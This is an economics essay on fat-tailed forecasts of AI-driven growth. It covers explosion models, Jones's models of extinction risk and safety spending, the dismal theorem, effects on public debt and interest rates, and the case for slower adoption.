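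Ord observes that a model with a singularity can fit well over a huge range of capability even if it fails before the end, because so much of the rise happens in a short time. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date. If a technology improves at a speed equal to its level times the logarithm of its level, that logarithm grows exponentially. The forecast can still have a fat tail without a singularity. If a forecaster's uncertainty about the rate of that exponential growth follows a bell curve, the tail for the level of technology falls even more slowly than a power law.

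Limits could also turn a boom into a collapse. Roodman simulated an economy that uses up a natural resource as it grows. The resource renews itself slowly, and at first its growing supply brings the explosion forward by about 1,000 years. But as the explosion approaches, the economy destroys the resource faster than it recovers, and output quickly falls to zero. Roodman hopes the simulation is unrealistic, partly because people would respond to the danger. Still, it shows that a physical limit could move some probability from the upper tail to the lower one.

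### Infinite means

Another objection is that an infinite mean is a fault in the model rather than a fact about the economy. This is largely right for the Student-t result. Suppose growth over the next 25 years has a central forecast of 2 percent a year and a scale of 1 percentage point, close to the standard deviation of 1.1 points that Christensen and colleagues found for world growth this century. Mean income is then 1.70 times today's under a bell curve, and 1.71 times today's under a Student-t with ten degrees of freedom if one ignores incomes more than a trillion times today's. The Student-t mean is infinite because of incomes about a billion billion times today's and above, which no forecaster has reason to consider.

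In that case, economists can cap the possible outcomes or choose another distribution without losing anything of practical importance. They can also change how they value outcomes. In *Expected Utility and Catastrophic Risk*, Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues derive the conditions a utility function must meet for expected utility to stay finite under heavy tails.

The infinite mean of an explosion model deserves more attention, because moderate outcomes already add a lot to it. In the earlier example, there was a 2.8 percent chance that after 25 years output would be more than 100 times today's but would not have exploded. Those outcomes alone add at least 2.8 times today's output to the mean, which is more than the median forecast of income. Capping output at a trillion times today's would make the mean finite but not useful. Forecasters would do better to report the chance of exceeding several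 thresholds, such as twice, ten times and 100 times today's income, since each probability is finite and has a clear meaning.

### Knightian uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A casino faces risk because the odds at roulette are known, while an inventor wondering whether a new product will start an industry faces uncertainty. On this view, explosive growth is a case of uncertainty, so it is a mistake to assign it any probability distribution, fat-tailed or not.

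The objection is strong against any single number. No experiment or historical frequency supports the 5 percent in the mixture. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists and AI experts and derived chances of growth above 10 percent that range from about 1 to 10 percent, depending on the group and the AI scenario. These chances are beliefs, so their average is not a measured frequency either.

But people who refuse to state a probability still have to act on one. A government that plans only for 2 percent growth acts as if other outcomes were unlikely or did not matter. A forecaster can respect Knight's distinction by using a range of probabilities and asking which conclusions hold throughout it. If the chance of the boom is anywhere from 1 to 10 percent, median income after 25 years is always 1.64 times today's, but the mean ranges from 2.1 to 4.9 times, so only the modest median is a robust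 conclusion. A bell curve fitted to past growth puts the chance of the boom at 1 in 80,000, which is far too low anywhere in this range, since even 1 percent is hundreds of times higher.

"Fat-tailed" here describes what people are justified in believing when the evidence cannot rule out several rival models, not a known property of the economy. Better evidence could make the tails thinner.

### Forecasts that remain useful

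A density forecast covers the whole distribution, so it can show the chance of a boom that isn't visible in the median. Surveys need to include questions about the extremes, such as the chance that growth averages more than 10 percent or that output falls by a fifth. Forecasters can test the middle of the distribution against events. Over 20 yearly forecasts, about four outcomes should fall outside the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. If ten do, the range is too narrow, which is a reason to distrust the whole distribution. Even a good record in the middle doesn't validate the tails.

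Conditional forecasts can separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about the economy, as they did in the survey by Karger and colleagues. But nobody can test a forecast whose condition never comes true, and even when the condition is met, the result may be unclear for years. Economists' median growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029 differed by only 0.7 percentage points between moderate and rapid AI progress. If yearly growth varies by 2 points, chance alone would typically move a five-year average by about 0.9 points.

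Early indicators could change the odds of a boom before growth itself does. If a development is five times as likely in a world heading for a boom as in one that is not, observing it raises the probability of a boom from 5 to 21 percent. In the three-regime mixture, this would raise the mean forecast of income from 3.4 to 8.3 times today's level, while the median would still be 1.64 times.

Indicators that separate the two worlds so clearly are hard to find. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. In October it released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model and withdrew three of them a day later because of an error. Li and colleagues caution that such figures measure activity. The figures do not show how much effective research the AI did, or whether each advance made the next one easier. It would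 be more informative to measure the quantities in the growth models, especially the share of research that AI can do without people and the improvement in software per unit of research effort. But several such measures may rise together only because companies bought more chips. A forecaster who treated each as separate evidence would then raise the odds of a boom several times for the same reason.

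## What fat tails change for policy and planning

A forecast with a fat upper tail can have an enormous mean, but a planner may have good reason to worry more about the lower tail, because an extra dollar matters less to rich people. Suppose satisfaction equals −1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1 (the CRRA formula with risk aversion a = 2). Doubling consumption raises satisfaction from −1 to −0.5. Infinite consumption would raise it only to 0, so doubling brings half the benefit of infinite consumption. Halving consumption lowers satisfaction to −2, a loss as large as the gain from infinite consumption.

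In the earlier mixture of growth regimes, a 5 percent chance of a boom accounts for half of mean income. By this formula, moving 2.1 percentage points of probability from ordinary growth to an outcome where income falls to half of today's level would cancel the boom's benefit, even though mean income would drop by only 0.7 percent.

However, the formula is an assumption about what people value. If a is 1, satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption. It rises without limit as consumption grows, so a large enough boom can outweigh almost any danger.

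### How much risk faster growth could justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, asked how large a chance of human extinction society should accept in return for faster growth. In the simpler of his two models, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, but each year of use brings a 1 percent chance of extinction. Society should keep using AI as long as

value of a year of life / a year's consumption < growth with AI / yearly extinction risk.

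Typical US estimates value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. This ratio is the left-hand side, and the right-hand side is 10, so the gamble is worth taking at first. As people get richer they have more to lose, and the ratio rises until it reaches 10. With a higher a, it reaches 10 much sooner.

| Risk aversion, a | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
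|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the right-hand side is 5, which is below 6, so society should not use AI at all, whatever the value of a. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration. With a at 1, a difference that nobody can measure therefore changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none. People would also disagree about the gamble even if they knew the odds, because those with low incomes gain more from extra consumption and so have reason to accept more risk.

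In the second model, society decides once whether to adopt AI and, if it does, faces the whole extinction risk immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth accepting.

| Risk aversion, a | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
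|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones sets the value of being dead at zero, so he adds a constant to the formula to make life worth living. With a set to 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. That is 6 today, when c is 1, and 7 if consumption is infinite. If consumption would otherwise never rise, people should accept at most a one in seven chance of extinction to make it infinite. But at Jones's discount rate, ordinary growth would bring half of that benefit anyway, so the limit falls to one in 14, or 7.1 percent.

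Longer lives would justify accepting far more extinction risk from AI than extra consumption would. Extra money is worth much less to people who are already rich, but a second century of life is worth about as much as the first. If AI halved the death rate, a society with *a* = 2 should accept an extinction risk of about 30 percent instead of 5 to 7 percent.

Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk of extinction if lifespans stay the same, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. It raises the acceptable risk if lifespans double, because future generations would live longer too. With infinite consumption and a = 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent in the first case and rises from 30 to 91 percent in the second.

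Few people would accept a 91 percent chance of extinction, which is a reason to doubt the model in that case. It treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, while many people think the risk of extinction is much worse. Jones acknowledges this, and also that a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make it safer. He adds that the futures with the largest gains also seem the most likely to bring extinction. If so, a forecaster who raises the odds of a boom also has to raise the odds of extinction.

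### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Even if developers will build advanced AI in any case, governments have to decide how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, started from the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

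Jones's baseline model assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction within a decade. Spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the avoidable part. With no weight on future generations, he finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which would cut the risk to 0.67 percent. He then varied the inputs in 10 million simulations. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

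These figures appear too high. At 15.8 percent of GDP, ten years of spending would cost about $134,000 a person. Cutting the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The equations seem to include the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. If all ten years of cost are included, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero.

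The argument for large spending therefore needs stronger assumptions than those in the baseline. The first dollar would pay for itself if the initial extinction risk were about 2.5 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the first dollar would return about two dollars. In a variation where Jones gives weight to one future generation, some spending would be worthwhile even at a risk of 1 percent. The first safety projects may also be cheaper than the model assumes, but nobody has measured how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk.

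### The dismal theorem

Climate economists had a similar argument about catastrophe more than a decade earlier. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, averaged 22 studies of how much the world would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and found about a 5 percent chance of more than 7°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 10°C. After allowing for gases that thawing soils would release, he guessed that warming over two centuries had a 5 percent chance of exceeding 10°C and a 1 percent chance of exceeding 20°C.

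He argued that such fat tails arise because scientists have never observed a world that warmed so far so quickly, so they must infer the odds from a model whose key parameters are uncertain. More data thins the tail, but not enough, for the same reason that estimating the spread of growth from data leaves a Student-t distribution.

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" concerns the value of an extra dollar in the future. If satisfaction is −1/c, where c is future consumption as a multiple of today's, an extra dollar is worth 1/c² times as much as it is today. In an illustration with invented odds, each tenfold fall in consumption is ten times less likely than the one before.

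| Future consumption (today = 1) | Probability | Value of an extra dollar (today = 1) | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 10 |

Each worse outcome adds more to the total than the last, so the expected value of a future dollar is infinite. Taken literally, this means society should give up almost everything today to secure a little more consumption in the worst futures. In the theorem, the probabilities shrink even more slowly than in this example, and the result holds for any CRRA formula in which a is above zero. An ordinary cost-benefit study can ignore outcomes beyond some point without much error, but no such point exists when the lower tail is fat.

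Weitzman suggested limiting the possible loss by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, much as safety agencies do for a single life. He did not recommend giving up everything to protect it. The recommended policy depends heavily on the value chosen.

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus agreed that the choice of distribution matters but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many kinds of uncertainty do not meet. The tail must be fat enough, and people's aversion to loss must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. In the table, stopping at one thousandth of today's consumption makes the total finite. Weitzman responded within weeks in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and two years later said he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind the approach than to its technicalities.

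Nordhaus's reply removes the infinity, but a finite loss can still dominate a decision if it is large enough and its probability is known only to within a factor of ten. Jones's models put a finite value on survival, yet their recommendations swing between extremes when the assumed risk doubles.

### Losses short of extinction

Less extreme losses are more likely. If revenue from AI disappoints, technology companies would stop building data centres, which would remove a large source of current growth. Shareholders and lenders would bear the losses. The chips would quickly lose value, whereas the railways built in earlier investment booms lasted for decades.

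Mass displacement could coincide with an economic boom. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, nearly 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed while GDP is a third higher than without AI. Average income doesn't show such losses. Under the −1/c formula, average satisfaction would fall by 0.11 if everyone lost 10 percent of their consumption, but by 0.2 if a fifth of people lost half of theirs and the rest lost nothing, even though total consumption would fall by the same amount.

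Attacks could come sooner than either because of the weak links that Jones describes. Someone with an AI that excels at software could hack a virology laboratory long before machines can do most work.

### Public debt

Rising debt gives governments a more immediate reason to care about AI and growth. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes projections for the US Congress, expects federal debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. Some officials and executives hope that growth from AI will make spending cuts and tax rises unnecessary.

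Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in the Brookings Institution working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, modelled four scenarios for AI's effect on the federal budget over ten years: a broad rise in productivity like earlier ones, a rise that also disrupts the labour market, one concentrated in health care, and a combination of all three. In the first scenario, a once-in-a-generation productivity gain would cut the yearly deficit from about 6 to 2 percent of GDP by 2036. Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, gives the improvement as $2.2 trillion.

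Side effects of AI could offset much of this improvement. Pringle (2026), in *Elon Musk says AI is the only way to fix*, reports an offset of half at best and two thirds at worst.

- **Longer lives.** Better medicine could add 3 million people of retirement age by 2036, all of them entitled to pensions and health care.
- **Fewer workers.** About 6 million fewer people would work, which reduces tax revenue and raises spending on income support.
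- **A lower labour share.** Income would move from wages to profits and other capital income, on which the government collects less tax.
- **Higher interest rates.** These would add about $60 billion to the cost of the debt.
- **An arms race.** Defence spending could rise by more than $350 billion over the decade.

The last two are small compared with an offset of more than $1 trillion a year, so most of the loss must come from longer lives and changes in the labour market. GDP growth affects the deficit far more than any other assumption, and it is also the assumption economists disagree about most.

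The labour share matters because the United States taxes wages more heavily than capital. The top federal rate is 37 percent on labour income, 21 percent on corporate profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Retirement accounts and charitable endowments shelter much of the remaining capital income from tax. Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's debt?* cites an estimate from the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, that the extra revenue from rapid AI-driven growth could be about half as large by 2030 if more of the income goes to capital.

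### What official forecasters assume

The CBO's 2026 projections include only a small effect from AI, which adds 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector over the coming decade (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*). The CBO has not published a figure for AI's effect in later years. It expects TFP in the sector to grow by an average of 1.1 percent a year over 30 years.

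Dynan and colleagues calculated what would happen if that growth were 1.6 percent instead. Their scenario adds a boost five times as large as the effect the CBO already assumes, and the boost lasts three times as long. GDP would be 5 percent higher after ten years and 16 percent higher after 30. Debt would reach 136 percent of GDP instead of 175, so the extra growth would offset only about half of the projected rise.

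Much of that improvement may also be illusory. Of the 39-point difference, 30 points come from spending that grows more slowly than GDP, and only 2 come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Under current law, pensions for people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages, so a boom would leave retirees further behind workers. The calculation also ties much spending on defence, education and transport to inflation for the first ten years, but Congress has kept such spending roughly stable relative to GDP for decades. If voters expect public services and benefits to keep up with private incomes, much of the 30 points will disappear.

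The OECD has treated AI as a possible gain on top of its main projection. Modern Diplomacy's *AI Boom Could Ease Debt Pressures, But Won’t Solve Fiscal Crises* (2026) reports that the OECD and economists who worked with Reuters estimated that AI could lower debt in OECD countries by up to 10 percentage points by 2036, but debt would still rise from about 110 to 140 percent of GDP. In Tuoi Tre News' *AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies*, Idanna Appio, a fund manager and former New York Federal Reserve economist, called productivity "like magic" for public finances but said that US fiscal problems go well beyond what it can fix.

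None of these estimates covers growth of 10 or 15 percent a year, but a finance ministry doesn't need a detailed debt plan for such a boom, because at 15 percent growth a fixed amount of debt halves relative to GDP in five years. The danger is borrowing as if the boom were certain. In the mixture of growth regimes, mean income after 25 years is 3.4 times today's level. A government that planned its spending around that mean would have a 95 percent chance of a revenue shortfall, and in the most likely case it would collect only about half of what it expected.

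### The neutral interest rate

Central banks face a related problem with the neutral interest rate, the real rate that neither speeds up nor slows down an economy running at normal capacity. They can't observe this rate, so they have to estimate it. Faster growth can raise it, along with other real rates, because firms borrow more to invest and households save less.

*Transformative AI*, Korinek's 2026 keynote at the Bank of England, described how workers who fear for their jobs save more as a precaution, which lowers the neutral rate instead. The strength of this effect depends on how much wealth households already have. In a fully automated economy, by contrast, the neutral rate would equal the output from a unit of capital minus depreciation. With the values in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, that is 0.50 − 0.10, or 40 percent a year.

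The CBO expects interest rates to rise by roughly as much as TFP growth does. Dynan and colleagues think the rise could be smaller if AI attracts foreign savings to the United States, or larger if it leads to continuing investment in computers and energy. In their calculation, if rates did not rise at all, debt after 30 years would be another 12 percent of GDP lower.

A central bank that misreads a productivity boom can set interest rates too low at first and too high later. Suppose that sustainable growth rises from 2 to 3 percent and the neutral rate rises by one point, but the bank notices neither change. Initially its rate is one point too low, which encourages too much borrowing and raises inflation. But output is growing by 3 percent a year while the bank believes that only 2 percent is sustainable, so the economy seems to overheat by another percentage point every year. If the bank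 raises its rate by half a point for each point of apparent overheating, as the widely used Taylor rule suggests, the two errors cancel after two years. After four years, its rate is one point too high, and people are losing jobs because the bank is fighting inflation that does not exist.

The opposite mistake is to believe in a productivity boom that has not happened. The central bank first sets rates too high, because it thinks the neutral rate has risen. Later it thinks the economy has spare capacity when it doesn't, so it keeps rates too low and lets inflation build. It may then have to cause a recession to bring inflation down. Both errors are hard to avoid because statisticians can take years to detect a productivity boom, as they did in the 1990s.

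Interest rates are also the wrong tool for some of the damage AI could do. If demand falls because one group of workers has lost its income, a rate cut stimulates the whole economy, including the parts that are already booming. Korinek argues that taxes and public spending can reach those workers directly, which would leave central banks free to deal with the economy as a whole.

### Ways of deciding

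The standard way to choose a policy is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add the results, and pick the policy with the highest total. This works well for decisions that depend on the middle of the forecast, such as next year's budget, but when a decision depends on the tails, one poorly known number can almost entirely determine the total, as Jones's choice between 1 and 2 percent shows.

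Another approach is to choose measures that do tolerably well in every scenario. Dynan and colleagues looked for such policies and declined to put probabilities on their scenarios. They suggest that the government could start a small modern version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It could also buy a modest amount of company shares through a public fund, so that the public would own part of the gains if income moved from labour to capital. The government could expand both quickly if AI proved disruptive. If it did not, the cost would be limited, since some workers will always lose jobs to new technology and trade. Most economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues also favoured retraining.

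Waiting for clearer evidence would let governments target their policies more precisely. But Dynan and colleagues point out that most discussion of how to respond to competition from China came only after the damage to American workers had become entrenched. Delay could also rule out some options, because the people who gain most from AI may become powerful enough to block higher taxes on capital.

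A rule that guards against the worst case can be too cautious, however. Suppose an insurance policy costs 1 percent of income in normal times and cuts the loss in a disaster from 20 percent to 8 percent. It raises average income only if the probability of disaster is above 1 in 13. A planner who minimises the largest possible regret would buy it even if that probability were one in a million, because the rule ignores probability. Policies that are also useful in ordinary times avoid much of this problem, which is the main attraction of help for displaced workers.

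Governments can also decide in advance what evidence would make them act. Dynan and colleagues propose laws that would start aid to workers if unemployment stayed above a set level, or stock purchases if capital's share of income did. Politicians who disagree about the odds of mass unemployment can still agree on what to do if it happens. Triggers don't help against a disaster that comes without warning, and one based on productivity growth could go off years late, given how long data revisions took to reveal the boom of the 1990s.

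### Slower adoption while learning

When risks are hard to reverse, governments might slow adoption until they know more. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023; journal version 2024) models an economy that can switch to a faster-growing technology one sector at a time. The technology might turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that had adopted it could not then go back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so adoption should start slowly and speed up later.

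In their numerical example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20 percent. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot abandon it. The damage is one to five times a sector's output. The chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 percent after 40.

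If the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8 percent, adoption should take almost 60 years. By their formula, nearly 80 percent of sectors should have switched after 40 years in the first case, but only about 30 percent in the second.

In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. A more capable system does more harm if it goes wrong, and fast growth makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters relatively little. This result does not depend on people disliking risk, because the model assumes that they care only about average outcomes.

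Companies would adopt the technology too soon because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on its use could correct this, but the right tax differs by sector, and regulators may not know enough to set it. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a simpler rule, under which low-risk sectors may adopt freely and high-risk sectors must wait until a set date. This rule can prevent the most dangerous uses from coming first when they are also the most profitable.

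The model assumes that society learns at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. This assumption fits dangers that researchers can find in a laboratory better than the many problems that appear only in use, such as a medical system that fails on unusual patients. If people learn mainly from experience, they will know little more after a long delay, and early trials in sectors that can easily reverse course would be better. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption could either speed up learning or add to the risk, but leave the question to later work. Their example also allows decades for learning, while some forecasters expect AI to surpass human experts within a few years.

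### The case against planning for extremes

A planner who takes every extreme outcome seriously can justify almost any policy. If satisfaction rises without limit as consumption grows, as it does when a is 1, infinite consumption is worth even a 99 percent chance of extinction. If people in the distant future count as much as people today, and AI does not lengthen lives, no extinction risk is worth taking. Both conclusions follow from their assumptions, but acting on the first would be reckless and acting on the second would paralyse a government.

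Money spent on preventing one catastrophe is also unavailable for preventing others. By Jones's baseline calculation, a 1 percent extinction risk justifies spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Five unrelated risks of that size, each considered separately, would justify spending 79 percent. Planners have to compare all such risks with one another and with ordinary needs, and they can't do that if a disaster only has to be imaginable to justify spending.

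Delaying AI as a precaution can also lead to deaths. Suppose, as in Jones's more hopeful cases, that AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent. Each year of delay would then result in the deaths of an additional one person in 200. To save at least as many of the people now alive, a one-year delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by at least half a percentage point. It might easily do so if it led to real progress in safety, but not if it only postponed the same risk.

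These objections are strongest against arguments that rely on tiny probabilities and unlimited values. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley accept that one common argument for preventing catastrophes gives so much weight to future generations that it implies people today should make extreme sacrifices for a small reduction in risk, which no democratic government could adopt as policy. They argue that governments don't need this argument, because standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on prevention than they do now.

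The researchers' median estimate of extinction risk was 5 or 10 percent, which is not a tiny probability. Their estimates are beliefs and could be far too high, but a government can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to act on a risk of even 1 percent. It would need evidence that a particular measure reduces the risk enough to justify its cost.
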